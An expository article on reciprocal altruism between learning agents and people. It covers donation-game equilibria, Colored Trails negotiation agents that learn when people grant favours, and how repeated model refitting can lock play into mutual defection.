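# Reciprocal altruism between learning agents and people who adapt to them

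## The games, the players and the two possible outcomes

In reciprocal altruism, an individual gives something up to help another, who later returns the help. The helper stops helping those who do not return it. The idea comes from biology, where it explains why animals that are not close kin help each other in this way. Economists apply it to people who deal with each other repeatedly, and computer scientists apply it to people who deal with learning agents, which are programs that change their behaviour as they gain experience with a partner.

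In *Learning Social Preferences in Games*, Gal, Pfeffer and colleagues (2004) built a program that bargains with people over resources both sides need. It had learned from earlier games that well-off players will often give something up for a partner who is badly off, so it asked for favours only in those situations, and the people it asked consistently agreed. Because each exchange stood alone, nobody could find out whether the program would ever return a favour. Gal and colleagues left reciprocity and punishment to later work on repeated games.

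When the same person and program interact repeatedly, the person also learns how the program treats those who were kind to it. If the program doesn't return favours, the person has good reason to stop doing them. The program's model still predicts generosity until its next update, when it learns to expect refusals. A strategic person may go further, working out how the program behaves and changing their own play to gain from it. Play can settle into an exchange of favours or into selfish play, in which neither side gives up anything to help the other. The subject here is which outcome occurs and why.

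### One round of the donation game

The donation game is the simplest model of such an exchange, and biologists use it in work such as *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game*. In each round two players decide at the same moment whether to do the other a favour. The favour costs the giver an amount c and is worth a larger amount b to the receiver. Throughout what follows c is 1 and b is 3. Giving the favour counts as cooperating and withholding it as defecting, which leaves a player with these points from a round:

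| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The player cooperates** | 2 | −1 |
| **The player defects** | 3 | 0 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Defecting earns a player 3 instead of 2 if the partner cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the partner defects. Either way, the defector is better off by the 1 point that doing the favour would have taken away. But if both players defect for this reason, they get 0 each, when cooperating would have earned them 2 each. Taking turns also earns less than mutual cooperation, because a player who gives in one round and receives in the next makes 2 points over the two rounds instead of 4.

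A player's best response is the behaviour that earns them the most, given what the other player does. In a single round, defecting is always the best response. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of behaviours that are best responses to each other, so neither player gains by changing alone. The only Nash equilibrium of the single round is for both players to defect. Nash equilibrium is the best-known solution concept, which is a rule for deciding which outcomes of a game count as solutions.

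It treats the two players alike. In many real dealings, though, one player effectively moves first. This leader (economists say "Stackelberg leader") commits to an action or a policy and expects the other player, the follower, to best-respond to it. Committing to an action achieves nothing in a single round of the donation game, because a follower who knows the favour is coming takes the 3 points and gives nothing. Over many rounds, however, a leader can commit to a policy of helping tomorrow only those who help today, and this changes which action earns the follower more points.

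Either the agent or the person can end up leading the bargaining. The agent leads if it has a fixed policy that people can observe and adjust to. An agent that always best-responds to its latest model of a person is a follower, whatever its designers intended, and a strategic person who understands this can shape what it learns by choosing how to act.

### What repetition changes

The continuation probability, written δ, is the chance after each round that another round with the same partner follows. The expected number of rounds is 1/(1 − δ), so δ = 0.9 gives ten rounds on average. The open end matters because if both players knew which round was the last, a self-interested player would withhold the favour in that round, since nobody could repay it. Expecting this, self-interested players would have no reason to give in the round before either, and the same reasoning would rule out cooperation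 in every earlier round.

With an open end, players can make their help depend on what has happened. Three strategies of this kind come up again and again:

- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the first defection and then defects for good.
- Win-stay-lose-shift cooperates if both players made the same move in the previous round and defects if their moves differed. The name fits because a player following it keeps its move after earning 3 or 2 and changes it after earning 0 or −1.

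Grim trigger carries the heaviest punishment, which makes it the natural place to ask how much future cooperation needs. Suppose the partner plays it. A player who keeps cooperating expects 2 + 2δ + 2δ² + …, which sums to 2/(1 − δ). A player who defects at once gets 3, and then faces a partner who will never help again; the best response to such a partner is to defect as well, for 0 in every later round. Cooperating is therefore at least as good when

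2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3, that is, when δ ≥ 1/3.

For a general cost c and benefit b, continued cooperation is worth at least as much as defection when (b − c)/(1 − δ) ≥ b, which simplifies to δ ≥ c/b, where δ is the continuation probability. Delaying the defection does not help, because the player faces the same choice with the same prospects after every round of mutual cooperation. The threat to defect forever is credible because once both players are defecting for good, neither gains by being the only one to give.

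Win-stay-lose-shift punishes more briefly. If one of two such players defects once, it earns 3, then both defect for a round and earn 0, and then both cooperate again. Without the defection, those two rounds would have been worth 2 + 2δ, so defecting gains nothing when δ is at least 1/2, or c/(b − c) in general. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived the same two thresholds for reinforcement learners, which are programs that learn by trial and error from rewards. In their version, the weight a learner puts on future rewards replaces the continuation probability. They also found that grim trigger, the harsher strategy, became unstable when learners put a lot of weight on future rewards and rarely experimented, while win-stay-lose-shift remained stable. A stray defection permanently ends cooperation between two grim trigger players, whereas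 two win-stay-lose-shift players are cooperating again two rounds later.

Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) point out in *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* that a self-interested partner can do no better against tit-for-tat, the most famous of the three, than to cooperate in every round. As long as nobody slips, two tit-for-tat players are in a Nash equilibrium at any δ from 1/3 upwards. But after one slip they take turns defecting and earn an average of 1 a round. The player whose turn it is to punish would do better to cooperate and return to 2 a round. So once mistakes are possible, the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate always rather than to play tit-for-tat.

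The best response to someone who always cooperates is to always defect. In *Win-Stay-Lose-Shift as a self-confirming equilibrium in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Kim, Choi and Baek (2021) traced chains of best responses through all sixteen fixed strategies that look back one round, with a small chance of error in every move. Most of the chains ended in permanent defection. The exception was win-stay-lose-shift, which sustained cooperation because it is the best response to itself whenever the helper gives up less than half of what the recipient gains. An agent that keeps refitting its model of a person and best-responding to the result can therefore end up in permanent defection even if each step is correct.

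### Two equilibria and no rule for choosing

Roughly stated, the folk theorem for repeated games holds that if the future matters enough, any pair of average payoffs that the game allows can result from some equilibrium, provided each player gets at least what that player could secure alone. In the donation game, a player can always secure 0 by never giving. Reciprocity at 2 points each is therefore an equilibrium outcome, as are permanent defection at 0 each and many lopsided arrangements in between, in which one side gives more often than it receives. Permanent defection remains an equilibrium even when the continuation probability is high enough to sustain reciprocity.

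Wolfe and Plotkin (2026) stress in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* that equilibrium analysis cannot predict which of these outcomes a group of learners will reach. The outcome depends on how the learners adapt and where they start.

Laboratory experiments with people support this. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, covering 157,170 choices by 2,415 people. They fitted a statistical model to the share of people who cooperate in the opening round, and gave its predictions for a game with the same incentives as a favour in which the giver loses 1 and the receiver gains 3. Below, a "match" means one whole repeated game against one partner.

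| Continuation probability | First match | Seventh match | Fifteenth match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 62% | 69% | 81% |

Players hardly respond at first to how long the game is likely to continue, but with experience they respond strongly and in the direction the theory predicts. Yet even at a continuation probability of 0.5, well above the one-third threshold at which reciprocity becomes an equilibrium, half of the experienced players still defect in the first round.

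One reason is doubt about the partner. The derivation for grim trigger assumed a partner who would cooperate, but a player who cooperates with a defector loses a point. Suppose the partner is equally likely to play grim trigger or always defect. Playing grim trigger then earns an average of 1/(1 − δ) − 0.5 points, and always defecting earns 1.5. Cooperation does at least as well only if δ is at least 1/2. At a continuation probability of 0.9, a 1-in-18 chance that the partner is playing grim trigger is enough to justify the risk. Dal Bó and Fréchette found high rates of cooperation only where conditions were this favourable. They also found that beliefs change with experience. People whose previous partner had opened by cooperating were 12 percentage points more likely to open that way with the next one.

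### Generosity, gratitude and self-interest

Robert Trivers named reciprocal altruism in *The evolution of reciprocal altruism* (1971). Trivers defines altruism as behaviour that benefits another organism, not a close relative, while apparently harming the one that performs it. It is reciprocal when the beneficiary later returns the help, and Trivers's model shows how natural selection can work against cheaters, who take help without returning it. Trivers's examples include cleaning symbioses, in which one animal rids another of parasites, and human friendship and exchange. The definition covers fish as well as people because it concerns what organisms do and how that affects them, not why they help.

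A person's reasons for cooperating matter a good deal to an agent that has to predict what they will do. Some people are unconditionally generous and give no matter what their partner does. Others like to repay kindness and will return a favour even if they never meet the giver again. Still others cooperate out of self-interest, for as long as their own giving brings favours back. All of them behave the same way while cooperation is going well, but they react very differently when a partner stops giving or when they learn that the game is about to end.

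Some of these cases differ in responsiveness, which is a player's chance of cooperating after the partner cooperated (p) minus the chance after the partner defected (q). Wolfe and Plotkin call this the degree of reciprocity and write it as r = p − q. Responsiveness is 1 for tit-for-tat and 0 for both always cooperating and always defecting, because neither of those depends on what the partner does.

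The responsiveness r also determines whether a self-interested partner gains by giving. The partner loses 1 now by giving one more favour. If there is a next round, that favour raises by r the chance of getting back one worth 3. Giving is therefore worthwhile when 3δr is greater than 1. In endless play, the case that Wolfe and Plotkin treat, this means r must be above c/b, or one third. Against tit-for-tat, r is 1, so the condition on δ is the same as for grim trigger. Against a person who gives unconditionally, r is 0, so a self-interested learner has no reason to give.

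This kind of generosity is rare in data on people. One of the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette surveyed was close to the present game, with a continuation probability of 0.75. The estimates for that experiment are that 39% of players used tit-for-tat, 32% used grim trigger, 14% always defected and none cooperated unconditionally.

Responsiveness is hardest to measure where cooperation works best. If nobody defects, there are no reactions to defection to observe, and Dal Bó and Fréchette note that a grim player then leaves the same record as someone who would have tolerated any defection. This ambiguity can affect how a learner plays. Kim and colleagues considered an observer who sees almost uninterrupted cooperation, with too few mistakes to show how anyone reacts to them. Three strategies fit that record, including unconditional cooperation and win-stay-lose-shift. If the observer thinks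 the three are equally likely, and the favour costs more than two ninths of its value, defecting except after rounds in which both sides defected will look like the best reply.

That reply is attractive when cooperation has a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3. Against an unconditional cooperator, it earns 3 points a round, compared with 2 for cooperating. Against win-stay-lose-shift, it earns five thirds, so a learner that mistakes this strategy for unconditional cooperation loses only a third of a point a round. A person's readiness to retaliate does not protect them from a learner that has never seen them retaliate.

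Responsiveness measures only how a player reacts to the partner's last move, but some players also react to their own. A win-stay-lose-shift player copies the partner's last move after cooperating, which gives a responsiveness of 1, and does the opposite after defecting, which gives −1. Averaged over both situations, this player can seem indifferent to the partner even though its choices always depend on what the partner did.

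Responsiveness alone also cannot be used to distinguish gratitude from calculation, since both produce a high value in the middle of a game. To separate them, an experimenter has to see what players do when they know there are no more rounds to come. Reuben and Suetens did this in an experiment that Dal Bó and Fréchette describe. Players chose one move to use if the round was the last and another if it was not, and some could also make their move depend on their partner's. They cooperated more when the game might continue. Very few cooperated in a round they knew was the last, even when told that their partner was cooperating in it.

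The survey also found that people who give away more in a simple sharing task cooperate more only where reciprocity cannot be an equilibrium. Self-interest seems to account for most of the returned favours in these laboratory games, though not for all behaviour in them. *Facing the Grim Truth*, an experiment in which people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots, found that some players had a persistent bias towards cooperation, which was associated with differences in character but not in cognitive ability.

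## A negotiating agent that learns when people will grant a favour

Gal and colleagues built their bargaining program for Colored Trails, a board game that Barbara Grosz and Sarit Kraus designed for studying how people and programs trade resources. Two players move across a four-by-four board of coloured squares. Each has four coloured tiles and tries to reach a goal square, and each move onto a neighbouring square uses up a tile of that square's colour. A player who lacks the right colours has to get them from the other player. Both can see the whole board and all the tiles.

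Reaching the goal is worth 100 points. Each leftover tile adds 5, and each square of remaining distance subtracts 10. One player, the proposer, may offer a single exchange of tiles. The other, the responder, can accept or reject it but cannot make a counter-offer. If the responder rejects it, both players keep their original tiles, so the proposer loses nothing by making the offer.

### Predicting who will accept

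The program always played the proposer, and to choose a good offer it needed to know how likely a person was to accept each one. Gal and colleagues described an offer by four features and let the program learn from recorded games how much weight people give each feature. One set of weights would not fit everybody, so they assumed a few types of responder. The version they used had two types, with shares of 36% and 63%.

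| Feature of an offer | Definition | Weight, 36% type | Weight, 63% type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual benefit | Responder's score with the trade, minus the score without it | 3.00 | 3.13 |
| Joint benefit | Both players' total with the trade, minus the total without it | 5.13 | 4.95 |
| Advantage of outcome | Responder's final score minus the proposer's | 4.61 | 0.47 |
| Advantage of trade | Responder's gain from the trade minus the proposer's | 0.46 | 3.30 |

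Both types care about their own score and the two players' total. They also like to do better than the other player, but the smaller group compares final scores, while the larger group compares how much each player gains from the trade.

To get from weights to a prediction, the program multiplies each feature (rescaled to lie between −1 and 1) by its weight and adds up the results. This sum, u, is the offer's value to that type of responder. The chance of acceptance is then

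P(accept) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

An offer with u = 0 has a 50% chance of being accepted. The chance is 88% at u = 2 and 12% at u = −2. The formula allows for mistakes, which are most common when the responder has little reason to prefer either answer.

Nobody had labelled the responders by type, so the program had to estimate the types and their weights together. It started from guesses and calculated the probability of each type given each recorded response. It then adjusted each type's weights to fit mainly the responses likely to have come from that type, and repeated both steps. When Gal and colleagues allowed a third type, the program assigned almost none of the population to it.

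The rule for choosing an offer follows directly. For every possible exchange, the program computes

expected score = P(accept) × (score with the trade) + (1 − P(accept)) × (score without it),

averages this over the two types according to their shares, and proposes the exchange with the highest result. In game-theoretic terms this is a best response to the model. It takes account of the present game only, so the goodwill of the person on the other side has no value beyond the answer to this one offer.

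### People, equilibrium and the learned agent

Thirty-two of the experiment's 42 participants played 192 games against each other, which supplied the training data. The other ten took part in a second phase that tested the finished agent. In each round, a person, the learned agent and two programs that used standard solution concepts all acted as proposers on the same board. All the responders were people. The researchers expected people to behave differently if they knew that some proposers were programs, so they led participants to believe that they were always playing with a human. Players earned one cent per point.

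The Nash equilibrium agent proposed the exchange that was best for itself among those that left the responder no worse off, so a purely self-interested responder would have no reason to refuse. The Nash bargaining agent proposed the exchange with the largest product of the two players' gains, which favours deals that are good for both. It made no offer if no exchange would benefit both. The results for the four proposers over 21 boards were as follows.

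| Proposer | Total reward | Accepted | Rejected | No offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned agent | 2,880 | 16 | 5 | 0 |
| People | 2,440 | 16 | 1 | 4 |
| Nash bargaining | 2,400 | 14 | 2 | 5 |
| Nash equilibrium | 2,100 | 13 | 8 | 0 |

One board shows where the differences came from. Without a trade, the proposer would have scored 75 and the responder 150. The equilibrium agent proposed a trade that gave itself 180 and the responder 155, and the responder turned it down. The learned agent and the human proposer both suggested 170 each. The Nash bargaining agent proposed 150 for itself and 190 for the responder, because it maximises the product of the two players' gains, and gains of 75 and 40 have a larger product than gains of 95 and 20. People accepted the even split, so the bargaining agent gave away 20 points more than it needed to.

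The learned agent's lead over the equilibrium agent was statistically significant at the 5% level, but its lead over people was significant only at the 10% level. Gal, Grosz and colleagues described the study again in *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks* (2010) and also reported a significant lead over the bargaining agent. The study used ten responders and 21 boards, so the ranking of the middle two is uncertain.

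The learned agent closed as many deals as people did but earned 440 more points, partly because human proposers often offered more than the responder required. Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Simultaneously Modeling Humans’ Preferences and their Beliefs about Others’ Preferences*, asked whether such proposers are generous or misjudge what others will accept. They fitted models to 536 offers in a related three-player game and found signs that proposers' beliefs about responders were slightly wrong, though the evidence was not significant at the usual 5% level. Proposers might also have offered more to reduce the risk of refusal, but Ficici and Pfeffer could not test this with their models. A learning agent can profit from generosity, misjudgement or caution, but only generosity involves a wish to help.

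How much people offer also depends on how the game is presented. In another experiment from the 2010 article, half of the 32 participants bargained on the Colored Trails board and half chose from a table of the same payoffs. Proposers using the board offered responders an average gain of 47.6 points, compared with 36 for those using the table. Board users made the Nash equilibrium offer 13 times and table users 57 times. A model trained on data from the board may therefore overestimate the generosity of people who see only payoffs.

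### The favour

On one board, the agent would have scored 45 without a trade and the responder 170. The agent proposed an exchange that would raise its own score by 25 points and lower the responder's by 20, and the person accepted. The training games contained only one case of a responder accepting a trade like this. The agent asked for such a favour four times, and people granted it every time.

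The four features suggest why the model rated the request so highly. Individual benefit is −20 and the advantage of trade is −45, which both count against acceptance, and joint benefit is only 5. But the responder would still finish 80 points ahead, and the smaller group gives heavy weight to finishing ahead. Gal and colleagues describe the person who accepted as altruistic, but the model has no separate term for pity or kindness and would make the same prediction for someone who gives up points easily while winning.

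The agent also risked no points by asking. If P is the chance of acceptance, its expected score from this request is 45 + 25P, which is never below the 45 it would get by staying silent. It gave up only the chance to propose something else. If the other three favours were about as large, all four together brought in about 100 points. That is less than a quarter of the agent's lead over the human proposers, so most of its success came from ordinary trades.

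If the two players took turns giving up 20 points to provide the other with 25, each would gain only 5 points from a favour in each direction. In a donation game with these amounts, grim trigger would sustain cooperation only if the continuation probability were at least 20/25, or 0.8, compared with one third if giving up 1 point provided 3.

The experiment could not show whether people would have kept granting favours. Participants might meet the same program more than once, but they did not know who they were facing and could not connect one request with the next. The agent also never played the responder, so nobody could ask it for a favour in return.

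The agent's model stayed fixed after training, so the agent would have kept asking for favours even if people had begun to refuse them. Refitting the model would correct this, but people could then refuse on purpose to get better offers.

### Favours that the other side can return

Three years later, Gal and Pfeffer's *Modeling Reciprocal Behavior in Human Bilateral Negotiation* studied people who met repeatedly. Ten participants played 287 games in 54 series of four to ten rounds, each series with one partner. The players swapped roles after every round, so whoever had just received an offer made the next one. The board also changed each round, which changed what each player needed from the other.

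The more benefit a proposer offered in one round, the more the partner tended to offer in the next (r² = 0.371), and similar correlations appeared across several rounds. This fits reciprocity, though two people who are always generous would also produce a run of generous offers.

To model the process, Gal and Pfeffer gave each player a running score for kindness, which they call merit. It starts at zero and changes after each round:

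new merit = old merit + (benefit given − fair benefit) / (largest possible benefit − smallest possible benefit).

All benefits here are to the partner, and the fair benefit is what the partner would receive under the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose the fair deal would give the partner 40 points and the possible deals range from a loss of 50 to a gain of 150. A proposer who offers 60 gains 20/200, or 0.1, in merit, and one who offers 20 loses 0.1.

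Merit affects a player's decision in two ways. Retrospective benefit is the satisfaction of repaying the partner for past behaviour. The model computes it by multiplying the partner's benefit from an action by the partner's merit, so helping the partner counts as a gain if their merit is positive and a loss if it is negative. Prospective benefit is what the player expects to earn in later rounds because of the present action. A generous offer raises the player's merit, which makes the partner more inclined to be generous next time. To compute this benefit, the program looks ahead through the remaining rounds, sampling a few possible boards because the future ones are unknown.

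The model adds these two features to the player's and the partner's immediate benefits, with weights learned from the data. Gal and Pfeffer compared versions of the model by how often a real offer fell in the quarter the model rated most likely and how often the model correctly predicted a response.

| Model | Offers in the top quarter | Responses predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Weights from one-shot games | 42% | 68% |
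| No reciprocity | 46% | 66% |
| Retrospective benefit only | 42% | 72% |
| Prospective benefit only | 51% | 70% |
| Both | 50% | 66% |
| Nash bargaining solution | 42% | 52% |

Prospective benefit predicted offers best, and adding retrospective benefit did not help. Gal and Pfeffer conclude that people's concern for the future matters more than their wish to repay the past. Only the offers support this, since retrospective benefit predicted responses slightly better and the two models scored equally on a measure of fit to all the data. Still, the result agrees with Reuben and Suetens's finding that very few players cooperate in a round they know is the last.

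Weights learned from one-shot games (first row of the table) also gave the worst overall fit to repeated play. If the 2004 agent carried its old model into a series of games, it would misjudge people even before they had adapted to it, because people already behave differently when they expect to meet again.

### Copying people or exploiting the model

Gal and Pfeffer planned to build two kinds of agent from their model. "Emulators" would copy people by choosing either the most likely action under the model or a random action according to the model's probabilities. "Maximizers" would choose whatever earned them most against their partner's predicted behaviour. Because the model describes people in general, a maximizer would also have to adjust it to each new person during play.

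Ficici and Pfeffer (2008), in *Modeling how Humans Reason about Others with Partial Information*, built emulator and best-response agents and tested them with 59 new participants. In their game, two proposers competed for one responder without seeing each other's tiles. The most successful emulator gained 1,739 points over 45 starting positions, slightly more than the 1,693 that human proposers gained from the same positions. The most successful best-response agent gained 1,575. It made greedier offers, and people accepted about 15 of them, compared with 26 of the emulator's.

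The best-response agent failed because its model of responders came from an earlier group of participants and did not fit the new one. The model wrongly predicted that people would accept aggressive offers, and an agent that maximizes its own score acts on this kind of error. The emulator used the same model but had also learned people's reluctance to make such offers. Copying people did not guarantee success, however, as an emulator that ignored the other players gained only 574 points.

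Responders gained 1,870 points from the best emulator and 572 from the best-response agent. In a longer relationship, they might have held the smaller gain against the best-response agent. But Ficici and Pfeffer wanted one-shot behaviour, so they gave participants an unrelated task between rounds to keep the games separate.

Later Colored Trails agents did bargain with the same person over repeated rounds, and without binding agreements. *A Cultural Sensitive Agent for Human-Computer Negotiation*, by Haim, Gal and colleagues, describes one such agent. An earlier one was the Personality Utility Rule-Based agent, or PURB. After each agreement, both players simultaneously chose which of the promised tiles to send, and the game continued until someone reached the goal or stopped moving. PURB tracked how reliably its partner delivered and how often they made generous proposals, and adjusted its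 own behaviour to match. Its designers set the weights by hand, so it was not the maximizer that Gal and Pfeffer had planned.

In the 2010 article by Gal and colleagues, PURB averaged 143 points against people, while people averaged 136 against each other, a difference that was not statistically significant. PURB did clearly better than people when each player needed the other's tiles to reach the goal, scoring 163 points to their 131. A larger test followed with 209 students in the United States and Lebanon. The researchers told the students that they were playing another person. In *An Adaptive Agent for Negotiating with People in Different Cultures*, Gal, Kraus and colleagues measured how much of the promised benefit each side delivered.

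| | Delivered by people | Delivered by PURB | People's score | PURB's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 65% | 62% | 146 | 170 |
| Lebanon | 92% | 98% | 180 | 159 |

PURB matched its reliability to its partners' in both countries, but this helped it only in the United States. In Lebanon, people kept most of their promises and still did better than PURB. PURB offered better terms to partners it rated as cooperative, and it accepted proposals that favoured them.

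PURB also measured reliability coarsely. It sorted partners into three equal bands and sent those in the top band everything it had promised them. A person who had been delivering every promised tile could therefore drop to 70% without losing any of PURB's deliveries. Lebanese participants who depended on PURB's tiles delivered 87% of what they had promised, while PURB delivered 99% to them.

These figures do not show that people had worked out the rule. Each participant played one game against PURB for a flat payment, so they had little time to study the agent and no money to gain by exploiting it.

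## An agent that keeps refitting its model of a person who responds

Unlike PURB's partners, a person who plays many rounds for points has the time and incentive to work out an agent's rule. An agent might respond to such a person with iterative modelling, in which it fits a model of the person, best-responds to the model, lets the person adapt, and fits again. Researchers later tried this with people in games with continuous choices, but the donation game is enough to show what can go wrong. The giver of a favour still loses 1 point and the receiver gains 3. The continuation probability is now 0.8, which gives five rounds on average, so two players who always cooperate can expect 10 points each.

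### A model that leaves out the agent's influence

The simplest model of the person is a single number x, the chance that they will cooperate in the next round. The agent estimates x from how often the person has cooperated so far. Fictitious play is the game theorists' term for best-responding to such an estimate.

The agent expects 3x − 1 points from a round if it cooperates and 3x if it defects. Defecting is better by 1 point whatever x is, so a more accurate estimate of x never changes what the agent does.

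Suppose the person plays tit-for-tat. The agent defects and earns 3 points in the first round and nothing afterwards, whereas cooperating would have earned it 10. Its data now contain one favour followed by a run of refusals caused by its own defections, so its estimate of x falls towards zero and the person looks selfish.

More data would not help. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, analyse learners who never consider the true model. Such a learner comes to believe whichever available model fits best. In one example, the coin is fair, but the learner considers only 0.25, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 as the chance of heads and becomes certain of 0.6. When the learner's actions also affect the data, play can settle into a Berk–Nash equilibrium, in which each player best-responds to the model that best fits the data their own play produces. Permanent defection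 is such an equilibrium for the agent and the tit-for-tat player, since x = 0 predicts every later round correctly.

### A model that includes responsiveness

A better model estimates the person's chance of cooperating after the agent cooperated (p) and after it defected (q), and so their responsiveness, r = p − q. By the condition derived earlier, cooperating pays when

0.8 × 3 × r > 1, that is, when r is above about 0.42.

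Suppose the person starts with p = 0.8 and q = 0.2, so r is 0.6. Each favour then uses up 1 of the agent's points and brings back 1.44 on average, whatever the person has just done. An agent that has correctly learned that the person reciprocates therefore does best to cooperate unconditionally, not to reciprocate. If it retaliated against a defection, it would save 1 point and lose an average of 1.44.

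The person now faces an agent whose own responsiveness is zero, and so gains by defecting.

| Stage | Agent | Person | Agent's points per round | Person's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the person adapts | Always cooperates | Cooperates 80% of the time | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| After the person adapts | Always cooperates | Always defects | −1 | 3 |
| After the agent refits | Always defects | Always defects | 0 | 0 |

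When the agent refits, it estimates p at 0. It has no new evidence about q because it has not defected, but q cannot be negative, so r cannot be positive. The agent switches to defection. The person keeps defecting, the agent's estimate of q also falls to 0, and every later refit produces the same model. The model's predictions are now perfectly accurate, and neither player gains by being the only one to change.

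This loop requires people to notice how their own moves affect a learner. Griessinger, Coricelli and Khamassi, in *Belief over Reward in Human and AI Competition*, found that many do. They had 64 people play a competitive game 100 times against each of two opponents, and fitted several learning models to the choices. For most participants, the best-fitting model was one in which players allow for the effect of their own moves on the opponent's next ones, but simpler models were a better fit for nearly a third. In another experiment, people played against machines, and those in the role favoured by the payoffs earned more against a machine that used fictitious play than against one that allowed for its own influence on them. The game offered no way to exchange favours, so these people may have been readier to exploit their opponent than they would be with a generous partner.

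### What smooth cooperation hides

The agent could protect itself by playing tit-for-tat. Suppose it does, and the person cooperates too, so both earn 2 points a round. The agent keeps refitting its model. It estimates p as 1 from its data, but because neither player has defected, its estimate of q has to come from something other than these data.

If the agent's software sets the missing estimate of q to 50%, r is 0.5 and the agent keeps cooperating. If the software uses the person's overall cooperation rate, which is 100%, r is 0 and the agent predicts that defecting won't reduce the person's cooperation. The agent defects whenever its estimate of q is above 0.58. So whether cooperation continues can depend on a default setting that has nothing to do with this person.

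*Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Levine, 1993) describes the general situation. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player best-responds to beliefs that are correct about everything that happens in play but may be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently. Unlike the agent that tracks only x, an agent in such an equilibrium may have a model that could describe the person perfectly but lack the observations to fit it.

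An agent can correct some mistaken beliefs by acting on them. If it thinks defection will go unpunished, it will defect and quickly find out that it is wrong. Against a tit-for-tat player, it loses 1.4 points on average if it returns to cooperating at once and accepts one round of punishment. Against a grim trigger player, it loses at least 7, because cooperation never resumes. But an agent that wrongly thinks nobody will return its favours does none, so it gets no evidence that it is wrong. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique* makes a similar distinction. A government that changes policy because of a false belief will see results that contradict the belief, but players may never leave a bad self-confirming equilibrium unless they experiment enough with other actions.

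### When both players know which round is the last

Iterative modelling is particularly regular when the game has a fixed length. Suppose both players know the game lasts ten rounds. In level-k reasoning, a level-0 player follows some simple rule, and each higher level best-responds to the level below. In this example, the level-0 player uses grim trigger.

- Level 1 cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth, when the partner can no longer retaliate. This earns 21 points against level 0, compared with 20 for cooperating throughout.
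- Level 2 expects a defection in the tenth round and so defects from the ninth. It earns 19 points against level 1, compared with 18 for waiting until the tenth.
- Level 10 defects from the start.

Each further level of "I think that you think" reasoning moves the first defection one round earlier. The player who goes up a level gains a point, but once the partner does the same, both are worse off. Two level-1 players earn 18 points each, two level-2 players earn 16 each, and two level-10 players earn nothing. If the game ends at random, there is no known last round for this reasoning to start from.

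People seem to take only a few of these steps. Ray, King-Casas and colleagues, in *Bayesian Model of Behaviour in Economic Games*, cite an estimated average of 1.5 across many games. Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, cite psychological research in which people rarely went deeper than two levels. If these figures carry over to the ten-round donation game, cooperation should break down only in the last round or two.

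Ray and colleagues studied recursive reasoning in a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives $20 and can pass any part of it to a trustee, who receives triple that amount and decides how much to return. In their model, players assume their partner reasons one level below them, and trustees differ in how guilty they feel about ending up with more than the investor.

In one simulated game with a self-interested trustee, the investor sent $15 and got $30 back, which raised its estimate that the trustee was the cooperative type from 50% to about 75%. The investor then sent the full $20. In later rounds the trustee returned less and the investor cut its investments. Twice, the trustee returned more to try to win the investor back.

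Some recursion helped in these simulations. Pairs of level-0 players never built trust, while level-1 investors with cooperative trustees earned the most. A player who understands that their partner is forming an opinion of them has a reason to behave well early. When Ray and colleagues fitted the model to 102 pairs of students, many of the anonymous pairs appeared to combine an investor above level 0 with a cooperative trustee, and investments in those pairs fell towards the end. But the model only went up to level 2, so fitting it could not have revealed deeper reasoning, and it tended to overestimate trustees' levels.

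### Stable models and good policies

The same kind of feedback occurs outside games. A bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge the borrower more interest, which makes default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues developed a general theory of such cases in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Let θ be a model's settings and D(θ) the data that result once people have responded to the model. Repeated retraining means finding the settings with the smallest average error on the current data D(θ), deploying them, collecting new data and starting again.

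A model is performatively stable if retraining leaves it unchanged because it is already the best fit to the data it produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the smallest error of all models when each is judged on the data it would itself produce. Finding an optimal model therefore requires letting the data change with each alternative, rather than holding the data fixed as one does to find a stable model.

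A simplified version of one of their examples shows the difference. A forecaster announces that a coin will land heads with probability 0.5 + θ, and the announcement changes the true probability to 0.7 + 0.2θ. The stable value of θ is 0.25, where both probabilities are 75%. But the average squared error is slightly smaller at θ = 1/3, because the coin is more lopsided and therefore easier to predict, even though the forecaster announces 83% when the true chance is only 77%.

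Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable model if the error measure is well behaved and the data shift only a little when the model changes. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal models are close together. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle. For example, if the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise, the retrained model alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

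The donation game doesn't meet these conditions. When the estimate of r crosses 0.42, the agent jumps from always giving to never giving, and a person's best response to it can change just as abruptly. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) stresses that stable models can be far from optimal and develops methods for finding the optimum directly. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that, in general, neither stability nor optimality implies the other.

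In the donation game, the corresponding approach is to compare policies by the responses they cause. The points below are expected totals for the whole game when the person best-responds to each policy.

| Agent's policy | Person's best response | Agent's points | Person's points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Always defect | −5 | 15 |
| Always defect | Always defect | 0 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | Always cooperate | 10 | 10 |
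| Defect first, then return 42% of favours and give nothing after a defection | Always cooperate | 13.3 | Just above 0 |

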